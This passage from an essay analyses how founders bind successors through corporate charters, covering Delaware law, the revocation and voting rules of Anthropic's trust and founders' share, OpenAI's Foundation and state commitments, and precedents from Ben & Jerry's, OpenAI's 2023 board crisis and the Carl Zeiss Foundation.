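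Both decisions leave room for founders to put a limit in the certificate. The difference between a certificate and a poison pill is partly about consent, although the judges relied on the wording of the statute. Shareholders vote on changes to the certificate, and anyone who buys shares later can read it, whereas a board can adopt a poison pill without asking anybody. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board through a class of shares in the certificate, so these cases do little to threaten that power. But a certificate can't override every rule of Delaware law, so a term in it may still be invalid.

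Founders later began to put such limits in a third place, contracts between a company and one of its shareholders. Ken Moelis's investment bank, Moelis & Company, signed one with him the day before it went public in 2014. The contract required his prior approval for 18 kinds of decision, covering nearly everything a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that these approval rights, and some of his powers over the make-up of the board, were invalid because they were not in the certificate.

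Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Since August 2024, a company has been able to promise a present or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions without that shareholder's approval, provided its certificate could lawfully have contained the same restriction. Directors can make this promise without a shareholder vote. The change did not cover pending lawsuits, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the earlier ruling because the fund had sued too late. The court reasoned that the company could have given Moelis similar powers lawfully, so the contract was not void from the start and was at worst open to a timely challenge. It did not decide whether such a challenge would have succeeded.

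A Delaware board can now bind later boards through a contract that the owners never approved. People who buy shares after the company has published the contract have notice of it, but existing shareholders may learn of it only after the directors have signed. The reversal in the Moelis case also hurts new shareholders, because the time for challenging a contract may have run out before they bought a share. Directors must still act loyally when they sign or carry out such agreements, so a shareholder may be able to sue over a particular decision even if she can no longer challenge the contract itself.

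### Old consent and new circumstances

Conditions can change after even a careful buyer agrees to the founders' terms. Suppose she pays $90 for a share when outside testing delays each new model by two weeks. Ten years later the tests take a year, customers have gone to faster rivals, and the share is worth $60. She can't escape the loss by selling, so keeping the share is weak evidence that she consents afresh to a year's delay.

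Founders can reply that the buyer agreed to a rule whose cost might rise, much as a borrower with a variable-rate mortgage agrees to an interest rate that might rise. Courts rarely release people from contracts just because the bargain has become expensive. This is a good answer if the founders warned her of the kind of change that occurred, but a less convincing one if nobody foresaw it. AI moves so fast that unforeseen changes may come within a few years of the purchase.

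Anthropic's prospectus described provisions for a future in which the trust's special share no longer exists, which the company said were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Buyers who accepted the prospectus also accepted those provisions.

The same is true of the rules for amending the certificate. A shareholder who gathers the required votes and repeals a safety clause breaks no promise she made by buying her shares. To call the repeal a betrayal, founders need another reason, such as the danger to the public or a personal commitment. A director who won her seat by telling the trustees she would defend the clause has made such a commitment, unlike an ordinary shareholder. Successors who fall short of the required votes must also accept the rules. If 70% of the votes favour repeal and the certificate has required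 75% since before they bought their shares, they can argue that the threshold is foolish, but not that it was imposed on them after they bought.

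## How charters can be revoked: the rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

A charter's revocation clause sets out who may end or change the charter's constraint, by what vote and after what delay. A shareholder who knows only that repeal takes 75% of the votes can't tell whether she could ever repeal anything. She also needs the clause's rules on whose votes count, who can call the vote, and whether a bare majority could lower the 75% first. In practice lawyers spread the clause over several documents, and at Anthropic one of the most important was still unpublished six weeks before the public could buy shares.

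### The parts of a revocation clause

Suppose a company's certificate of incorporation requires outside testers to examine every new model, but lets the holders of at least 75% of all votes remove the requirement. They can do so only once the company has been listed for five years, and only at a meeting with six months' notice. The company must publish the testers' opinion of the proposal before the meeting. Nobody may use this procedure to change the company's purpose.

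Here the shareholders hold the power to revoke. The founders could instead have given it to trustees, employees or a public official, or required two such groups to agree. Founders also have to decide who can start the process. If directors must propose the amendment, as they ordinarily must in Delaware, the owners of 80% of the shares cannot amend the charter when the directors refuse. They would have to elect new directors first, and they may never be able to replace enough of them where trustees choose most of the board.

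The 75% could be a share of all outstanding votes or only of votes cast, and the company could count all shares together or each class separately. Delaware law also gives the holders of a class their own vote on any amendment that would harm that class's powers or special rights. A guardian who holds a single share of a special class can therefore veto such an amendment no matter how many ordinary shares support it, unless the founders included a way to bypass the veto.

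Six months' notice is the kind of compulsory delay that Jeremy Waldron thought sufficient protection against panics. It also hinders a bidder who wants the testing clause removed before buying the company, because he has to keep his offer open for six months. But it doesn't stop owners who have disliked the clause for a decade from removing it.

The end of the five years after listing is a trigger, an event that must happen before the power to repeal begins. Other triggers end a constraint without any vote, as a sunset clause does. Drafters need to define both kinds carefully. If a power ends when a founder "leaves", for example, that could mean when she resigns, sells her shares or dies, and these events may be years apart.

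Publishing the testers' opinion helps shareholders judge the proposal, but publishing the clause itself matters even more. Unless it is published, outsiders can't tell whether it is a strong restraint or exists only for show, and owners who want to repeal it don't know how many allies they need.

Founders must also protect the threshold itself. If a bare majority could lower it from 75% to 51%, that majority could then repeal the testing clause. Delaware law prevents this. When a certificate requires a larger vote than the statute does, only that larger vote can change the requirement. But a company could also escape the clause by merging into another whose certificate lacks it, and a class vote on "amendments" may not cover a merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred shareholders vote on a merger that would have wiped out their rights, but only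 because their certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, shareholders whose certificate lacked those words had no such vote.

### Who can block a change

If a change needs at least a share *q* of all the votes, any group that holds more than 1 − *q* can block it, because everyone else together holds less than *q*. A blocking group needs more than 25% of the votes under a 75% rule, and more than 15% under an 85% rule. Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% therefore makes the smallest blocking group two fifths smaller.

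Shareholders who don't vote make repeal even harder if the rule requires a fraction *q* of all outstanding votes. If only a fraction *t* of those votes are cast, supporters need *q*/*t* of the votes cast.

| Share of all votes needed | Who can block | Support needed if 90% of votes are cast | Support needed if 80% are cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Holders of 50% | More than 55.6% | More than 62.5% |
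| 75% | Holders of more than 25% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| 85% | Holders of more than 15% | 94.4% | Impossible |

At a listed company, where many small investors never vote, an 85% rule can make repeal practically impossible. The founders could write the rule to count only votes cast, but then a small, well-organised group might win repeal when few others vote.

Separate class votes shrink the blocking group further. Suppose investors hold 80 votes, employees hold 20, and a change needs 75% of each class. Employees with six votes, only 6% of the total, can block it.

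The people who block a repeal need not care about the mission. If repeal requires 85% of the votes, an investor with 16% could refuse to release the company from its safety clause until the others paid him. Founders who set a high threshold give a veto to whoever holds the last few per cent needed for repeal, and they may not know who that is when a repeal comes to a vote.

### Anthropic's trust before the listing

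In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers provided three ways to make material changes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust or its rights. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change, or a supermajority of shareholders could make one without the trustees. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

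The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors is sensible, because once the trustees choose most of the directors, they would be making such agreements with their own appointees. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that on 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced Vas Narasimhan's appointment to the board and said that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. Under the 2023 terms, no later change could be made without the shareholders.

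The same procedures applied to the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the trust and the company, so opponents could not get around them by amending a less protected document. If the certificate had required 85% while a bare majority could rewrite the trust agreement, that majority could have changed who controlled the trust's special share without changing the share itself.

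Anthropic called the shareholders' power to act alone a "failsafe". It required a larger supermajority as the trust gained board seats, reasoning that by then people would have more experience with the trust and less need to adjust it, and that the technology would be more dangerous.

By Jefferson's reasoning, this is backwards, because the threshold rose just as newcomers were becoming the majority. The people who wrote the rule could change it more easily than the people who inherited it. Anthropic is right that cutting corners has more serious consequences when models are more powerful. Its argument from experience is weaker, because people learn little in quiet years about a trust meant for extreme events. The threshold could rise before they had gained the experience that was supposed to justify it.

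Some shareholders also got a right to sue the trustees. Because the trust has no beneficiaries to take the trustees to court, Delaware law lets its founders name others to enforce it. Anthropic named the company itself and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Suing trustees for neglecting the trust's purpose would not abolish the trust, but the threat of a lawsuit might make them cautious, and those who can sue are mostly people who would gain if the trustees did less.

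### The missing thresholds

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large the supermajorities were. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, objected in 2024 that outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the trust had any power. If overruling the trust took 90% of shareholders, it would be strong, but if it took only 60%, the trust might have very little power, particularly if a few large investors held most of the votes. He wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

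Stein-Perlman then obtained the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. It reportedly set a threshold of 75% at first, rising to 85% once the trust's powers had been in place for some time. The certificate also had an alternative test that counted the founders' shares and the investors' preferred shares separately. Still, the thresholds made the worst case less likely, which mildly reassured him. If the threshold was 85%, investors with more than 15% of the relevant votes could protect the trust from all the others.

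But a percentage in a certificate may be enough to overrule the trustees, or it may be required in addition to their consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) read the certificate as it stood that October, before the listing, and found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. The certificate did allow the trust's Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only with the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

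A trust agreement could require the trustees to surrender their share, or to vote it in a particular way, whenever a large enough majority of the company's shareholders demanded it. The trustees' separate class vote would then not stop the shareholders, because the trustees would have to cast it as instructed. If the agreement contains such a term, Morley and colleagues described the arrangement accurately in 2023, but anyone who read only the certificate would think the trust much safer than it was.

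The voting agreement, another unpublished contract, adds to the doubt. The certificate implies that the trust is a party to it, and loops points out that it might commit the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. If it did, the trust could keep all its formal powers but have little freedom in how it used them.

The trust had already lost its majority on the board without any amendment to the certificate. In October 2026 the certificate gave the trust four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally entitled to break a tie. The trustees could restore their majority at any time by filling the seat.

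### Who can direct the founders' votes

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, published a version on 26 October and published an amended one on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The shares were trading by 19 November. The public therefore had at most just over three weeks to read the new rules about control before trading began, although reports of the founders' special share had appeared in September.

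The trust's Class T share gives it power only through seats on the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* therefore concludes that the trustees cannot fire the CEO themselves and would have to replace directors until they had a board willing to dismiss him.

The founders' Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares the company issues, so they can't lose their majority through dilution, as they could with a fixed number of votes. Founder LLC holds the share, and each continuing founder, including Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express notes.

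The founders normally decide by majority, so at first four of the seven can direct half the votes in the company. When only three founders remain, two will be enough. Some decisions need more than a majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus.

If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes generally follow the votes that Class A holders cast, provided enough of them take part. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three over a proposal that 60% of the Class A votes support. The Class F votes then also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. An even split among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the other shareholders, though the founders keep some influence through their own Class A shares, which they can vote as they please.

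### Who can overrule the trust now

The new arrangement still allows the trust to be overruled, but by different people. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and each employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

In 2023 Anthropic described a failsafe that would protect shareholders' interests against the trustees. By 2026 the override described by thezvi belonged to employees and founders who have promised to give away much of what they own. They have less to gain personally from scrapping a costly safety rule than an investment fund has. But they may be no better at judging such a rule, since they have spent years building the models and, even with their shares pledged, a delay can ruin a project they care about.

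It is less clear how large a vote the founders and employees need, or what part Class A holders play. Libnanews notes only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. The old 75% and 85% thresholds may not have survived the listing. If they did, their effect would depend on whether Class F votes on the matter. The table below assumes that the thresholds survived and that all the founders want the change.

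| Threshold | Votes needed if Class F counts | Votes needed if only Class A counts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Class F and about half of Class A | 75% of Class A |
| 85% | Class F and about 70% of Class A | 85% of Class A |

If Class F counts, the founders can protect the trust on their own, since they hold 50.1% and need no more than 25% or 15% to block a change. They also hold most of the votes needed to abolish it. If only Class A counts, they have much less power to do either. They own roughly an eighth of all the company's shares, but a larger fraction of Class A, because partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes. They could block an 85% vote on their own only if they held more than 15% of Class A.

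All voting shareholders ordinarily vote on amendments to the certificate, which suggests that Class F votes would count. An amendment that harmed the Class T share would ordinarily also need the trust's approval in a class vote, and the directors would have to propose it. A true override must therefore bypass both the trustees and a board on which most directors hold seats reserved for the trust. The terms for one would most naturally be in the trust agreement, which outsiders should read first if they want to know how strong the trust is. In October, loops thought the listing might make that agreement public, along with the voting agreement.

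Anthropic had by then shown that the arrangement could change. Before the listing, the certificate gave the trust four seats outright, while the new terms give it three and a shared say over the fourth. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, citing The Information, reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the new structure. Under the 2023 terms, a material change to the trust's rights also needed the trustees' agreement, unless a supermajority overruled them. So within about three years of the trust's creation, living people had weakened its control over the seat it needs for a majority, before most of the founders' successors had arrived.

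### What happens when the founders' share ends

The company takes back the founders' share, without payment, if too few founders remain eligible. The number must stay below three for 90 days, and the company must then wait another 450 days, so the special votes may last close to eighteen months after the departure that leaves fewer than three eligible founders. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the special votes.

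In September CNA reported that the founders would keep control as long as three of them held a minimum number of shares. A founder who stayed at the company but sold or gave away too much stock might therefore no longer be "eligible". All seven have pledged most of their wealth to charity, so the size of that minimum could matter quite soon.

The long wait gives the other shareholders time to find candidates for the board and decide what they want. It could also leave one or two founders holding a share that carries half the vote for more than a year, unless the detailed conditions in the prospectus prevent it. That might help a founder who expected to lose an argument with the next generation.

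Once the Class F shares are gone, Class A holders will decide general questions and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board's staggered three-year terms are a stronger defence against these shareholders than they look, because Delaware law lets shareholders remove the directors of a staggered board early only for serious misconduct or some other good cause, unless the certificate says otherwise. If the board still has seven members, shareholders who won every seat open to them over successive elections would hold three.

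The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time as Class F, so both groups that can now overrule the trust would lose their special votes, while the trust would keep its own share. For the dead-hand objection, the most important question about the charter is who could overrule the trustees after that. If the power passed to a supermajority of Class A holders, the founders' successors would have something like the 2023 failsafe. If it passed to nobody, the trust would become hardest to remove just when its creators had left, and their successors could remove it only with the trustees' agreement or a change in Delaware law.

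The provisions Anthropic made for flexibility would leave some constraint in place even if the trust lost its share too. KSL reports that if the Class T share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This protection is modest, because directors of a public benefit corporation have a good deal of freedom in balancing their duties, and a new holder of the share could choose directors who would favour profit.

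The company's public benefit purpose may be easier to repeal than the trust. Because Delaware no longer requires a two-thirds vote, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to end the company's public benefit status, provided the certificate sets no higher threshold and the directors propose the change. The founders and trustees would therefore check one another, since the directors chosen by the trust could refuse to hold the vote. After the founders have gone, a simple majority of Class A holders could end the status, but they would also need those directors to propose it.

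### OpenAI

Investors in OpenAI have no comparable failsafe. They own most of the shares, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace every director of the business, so investors can't elect a board that would propose an amendment. If a board proposed one anyway and it would harm the Foundation's special class of shares, Delaware law would give the Foundation a separate vote on it. The blocking rule hardly matters here because the Foundation could stop an amendment at either stage, even if every investor supported it.

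The Foundation can still agree to give up its own powers. Its directors run a charity, so they are not allowed to give away something valuable just because investors want it. But they might sincerely decide that the charity would do better with less control and more money. If the two boards still overlapped as much as they did at the restructuring, directors who wanted more freedom for the business would also be deciding, as Foundation directors, whether to grant it.

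The attorneys general of Delaware and California therefore matter more than any shareholder. Delaware's oversees the OpenAI Foundation as a charity formed under Delaware law, and California's oversees charitable property in California. Both investigated the restructuring and could have gone to court to stop it, but they let it proceed in return for commitments. California's attorney general recorded these in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware's recorded them in a statement that she would not object.

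The commitments cover the Foundation's right to appoint the board, the stricter duty on directors in safety matters, and a safety committee. The committee stays under the Foundation and can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the board of the business.

Whose approval OpenAI would need to loosen a commitment depends on where it made the commitment. Changing a term in its certificate of incorporation would require the directors to propose an amendment and the shareholders to approve it. The Foundation would also vote separately if the change affected its special rights. If OpenAI changed a promise to an attorney general without that official's agreement, it would risk a lawsuit. It made separate promises to each state, so California's consent would not release it from its promises to Delaware. To loosen a term that appears in all these places, OpenAI would need every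 one of these approvals.

Some of the commitments require notice rather than consent. OpenAI promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to the business's governance. This gives her time to object, and perhaps to sue, but a change can go ahead if she does nothing.

This arrangement gives part of the power of revocation to a public authority, much as Turgot and Mill wanted for endowments. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have no shares to profit from, and voters in each state elect them. The dead-hand objection is therefore weaker against these promises, because the officials who can release OpenAI from them answer to living people. But those people are the voters of two states, and the company's owners and the rest of humanity have no such vote.

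Attorneys general also have interests of their own. California's attorney general welcomed a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state. A later one, faced with a threat to move thousands of jobs to Texas, might decide that a safety committee's powers were negotiable. He could also do nothing while the company drifted from its promises, and a member of the public would find it hard to make him act. Either way, one official could weaken the commitments without a supermajority vote, which may be much easier than getting 85% approval.

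### The revoking parties compared

The table shows who can end or loosen each constraint. For Anthropic's override as it has stood since the listing, it is clearer who the parties are than what vote they need.

| Constraint | Who can end or loosen it | Vote or consent needed | Delay or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust, on the 2023 terms | Trustees and shareholders | Agreement of both | None reported |
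| | Trustees and directors | Agreement of both | Only until the trust could elect a majority of the board |
| | Shareholders alone | A supermajority, reported as 75% and later 85%; loops found no such override in the 2026 certificate | Threshold rose as the trust gained power |
| Anthropic's trust, since the listing | Founders and employees together, according to thezvi | Unclear | Their special shares expire together |
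| The founders' Class F share | Nobody needs to vote | None | Fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, then 450 days; or the end of Founder LLC |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Directors and shareholders | A majority of the votes, unless the certificate demands more | None under the general law |
| The Foundation's control of OpenAI's business | The Foundation, with the directors it appoints | The Foundation's consent; investors can't override it | Control lasts while it holds the special class of stock |
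| OpenAI's promises to the two states | OpenAI and the attorney general concerned | That official's agreement, separately in each state | Advance notice to Delaware of significant governance changes |
| Any of the rules that rest on Delaware's corporation law | Delaware's legislature | An ordinary change in the law, within constitutional limits | Whenever it chooses |

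## What happened when founders bound their successors

A revocation clause sets out who may end a constraint, but not how people will respond when a constraint they can't end starts to cost them money. The closest precedent for AI firms is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) identify only three firms that have taken investors' money while letting self-appointed guardians pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI caused "double trouble" by harming or endangering investors and also achieving the opposite of what they wanted. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration over one of these disputes, which is a reason to check the argument against the evidence.

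### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through a second class of shares after the company went public in 1984. By 1999 the stock had lost nearly half its peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. Food Online (2000) reported that the founders would have preferred to stay independent but hoped their social mission would grow under the new owner.

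To secure the purchase, Unilever agreed to an unusual board of eleven. Nine were independent directors who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed, so Unilever could not vote them out. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was responsible for the social mission and the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

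Unilever negotiated the terms itself, so it can hardly complain that it never consented. But the people on both sides later changed. The first nine directors had sat on the company's board before the sale. As they left, they passed their seats to people whom neither Unilever nor the founders had picked. Control of the founders' restraint on Unilever thus passed to other living people, which is a different problem from rule by the dead.

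For about two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disagreements in private. The directors say they stopped a plan in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Under Unilever, Ben & Jerry's spread from four countries to more than forty and its revenue rose more than fivefold, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026).

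In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors, led by their chair Anuradha Mittal, objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Israeli law doesn't let a company refuse customers because of where they are, so Zinger could not stop selling in the West Bank and continue in Israel. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the directors publicly disowned that promise.

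Unilever left the agreement unchanged. In June 2022 it settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring to him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, for as long as he liked, in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors sued Unilever for breaking the agreement and settled that December, so no court finally decided whether the transfer was allowed.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they sought. This is clearly true of sales, because a licence with an end date became a permanent right. It is slightly less clear for the brand, because Zinger did not receive the English trademarks.

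Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors had strayed from the company's "historical social mission", which they describe as limited to matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to certain farming methods. But the articles of incorporation they quote also commit the company to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities" and require it to be nonpartisan. The directors could cite the commitment to eliminating injustice, and Unilever could cite the requirement to be nonpartisan. Cohen and Greenfield, who no longer ran the company, took the directors' side in a *New York Times* article that July. Their support does not settle what the agreement meant, but it makes it harder to say that the directors had betrayed the founders.

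### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter list heavy losses, but the evidence that the dispute caused them varies a good deal.

| Loss or event | Link to the dispute |
|---|---|
| At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities | Direct: the states were acting against a boycott of Israel |
| Lawsuits in Israel and the United States, and an investigation by Israel's competition authority | Direct: they concerned the licence or its consequences |
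| Promises in the 2022 settlement, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups | Direct: Unilever made them to settle the directors' lawsuit |
| A fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value in July 2021 | Uncertain: Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time |
| Chief executive Alan Jope's announcement in September 2022 that he would retire | Weak: it also followed a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK, and an activist investor's arrival |
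| The separation of Unilever's ice cream brands, announced in 2024 and completed in 2025 | Possible: Unilever said that it wanted to win back shareholders' confidence |

The $10 billion figure needs particular care. Fried and Reiter support it with a news report of a fall of up to 6%, or about $9 billion of Unilever's value of about $150 billion at the time. But the report's headline attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but that period runs into January 2022, when investors sold Unilever shares because they disliked its bid for GSK's consumer health business.

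The pension funds did sell their shares, but the holdings were small. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion, or less than 0.7% of Unilever's value, and selling shares passes them to another investor while leaving the company intact. Unilever certainly lost money, time and goodwill in the dispute, but the fall in its share price doesn't show how much. Estimating the dispute's effect on the price would require comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the days after the announcement, and separating out the effect of the financial results.

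### How the owner removed the guardians

The 2022 settlement soon led to another dispute. The directors sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and silenced statements about Gaza. Unilever denied this, and an arbitrator had already found that one of its refusals to approve donations was reasonable. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, and said that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. That September Greenfield resigned in protest at Ben & Jerry's loss of independence.

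In December 2025 Unilever completed the transfer of its ice cream brands to a separate company, Magnum. Around the same time Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws, the internal rules that rank below its articles, to limit independent directors to nine years in office. The limit counted years already served, so it immediately disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Six of the eight board members had left by late January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever.

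Magnum told Marrow that its changes fit the merger agreement (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). The former directors call them corporate overreach. Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive conduct and of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). These are her opponent's claims, and she is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Even if they were true, the original terms would have left the decision to remove her to her fellow directors.

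On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules. The founders' side had considered enforcement in 2000, and Food Online reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. A founder who relies on such a right needs to check who holds it, which promises it covers, and whether the holders keep it after the owner removes them.

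Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen argued that the company had added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson said that the appointments complied with the merger agreement. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that in October he and Greenfield discussed separating the company from Magnum and giving its employees shares, but Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale. Cohen told the *Wall Street Journal* that all he could do was try to build more public pressure on Magnum to sell, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

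By December the foundation said it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum called this account a "mischaracterization". Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, also reports that the brand's sales had grown 9% over the year to date. Its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, has breakfast with Cohen every six to eight weeks but points out that Cohen has no formal role.

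The founders wanted the company to keep taking positions that its owner might find inconvenient, and it is hard to say whether that aim has failed. The company still campaigns, and Magnum lists recent statements on immigration enforcement, Iran and free speech. But for now, people acceptable to the owner decide which positions the company takes, and Cohen says that Magnum won't let it criticise President Trump.

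### OpenAI in November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole business, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's could not even hire its staff. OpenAI's investors had no vote on who its directors were, and the company had warned them that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The chairman, Greg Brockman, left too. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. OpenAI's chief strategy officer accused the directors of breaching their duty by letting the company die. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Nobody asked a court to overturn the dismissal.

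The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and about 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. The directors could have refused and kept full legal control, but the company might have had hardly any staff left. An engineer who left alone might have given up valuable shares for very little. But if nearly everyone left, the shares of those who stayed would be worth almost nothing, so each signature made it safer for the next person to sign.

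The pressure also divided the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, said publicly that he regretted it and signed the employees' letter. Late on Tuesday night in San Francisco, the company announced that Altman would return. Every director except Adam D'Angelo left the board, and two new members joined him.

No one amended the charter during those five days. It let the directors choose their own replacements, and they chose people whom Altman and the investors could accept. Directors can still resign under an entrenched rule that prevents outsiders from dismissing them.

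This is also a poor example of successors rebelling against founders who had left. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all co-founders, and according to TIME, Altman had helped design the structure that allowed the board to dismiss him. The episode is closer to a founder binding himself and then being freed by employees, who threatened to leave for another company if he wasn't reinstated.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as double trouble because the directors endangered the investors, Altman stayed, and prominent researchers who were thought to care most about safety later left to start rivals. They name Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman. But both had signed the letter demanding his return, so their departures don't simply show that the side concerned with safety lost. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that safety may not have been the directors'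 main reason for dismissing him. The episode did show that the board could not use its strongest power against a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep.

OpenAI's guardians still have great formal power after the 2025 restructuring. Holders of two thirds of the shares not held by the Foundation may remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. But Fried and Reiter doubt that the current guardians will soon repeat the events of 2023. Rivals have caught up, so stopping a project at OpenAI would protect the public less, and the engineers could take it to another company.

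### The Carl Zeiss Foundation

In a much older German case, there were no outside investors to override. The physicist Ernst Abbe, partner of the instrument maker Carl Zeiss in Jena, created a foundation in Zeiss's name in 1889, the year after Zeiss died. In 1891 Abbe transferred his own shares in the optical works and in a related glassworks, now called Schott, to the foundation.

Abbe's statute of 1896 made it the businesses' purpose to remain economically secure, meet their duties to employees, and support science and the people of Jena. It gave employees rights to paid holidays, pensions and compensation on dismissal. It also prohibited discrimination based on religion or politics, and limited the highest manager's pay to ten times an average worker's. The statute therefore mainly bound managers and the officials who administered the foundation. It also bound Abbe for several years, because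 he helped to manage the firm until 1903.

Abbe allowed later administrators to amend the statute, but apparently only where changes in law, technology or the economy had made a provision unworkable or pointless. This resembles cy-près more than an ordinary shareholder vote, because anyone who wants a change has to show that new circumstances justify it, rather than simply prefer a different rule.

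Abbe had put the foundation under the department of the grand duchy of Saxe-Weimar that looked after the university, and he could not foresee that the department would disappear. After the Second World War, American forces moved many of the firm's scientists and managers west, and the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the works in Jena. Two firms, one on each side of the border, then fought over the Zeiss name for decades. The foundation's statute had survived, but in a case that reached Britain's House of Lords in 1966, the judges had to consider whether an East German district council could act under it in place of the old department.

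The two sides came back together after German reunification. Until 2004 the optical works and the glassworks were legally part of the foundation itself, so the debts of one could threaten the other. That year's reform turned them into separate joint-stock companies, Carl Zeiss AG and Schott AG. The foundation became the sole shareholder of both and may not sell its shares in either. It no longer runs the businesses directly, and it uses its dividends to support science. The reform replaced many of the arrangements of 1896 but kept the ownership that Abbe had wanted to protect.

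Abbe's main aim has therefore lasted for well over a century, partly because the parent companies had no shareholders outside the foundation who stood to gain from ending it. AI firms can't easily copy this arrangement, because they need more money than their founders or donors can supply.

### Danish foundation-owned companies

Foundations also control many businesses in Denmark, including the brewer Carlsberg. In "Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners" (2018), the economist Steen Thomsen and three co-authors found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite the group's finding that about 60% of such companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of other companies.

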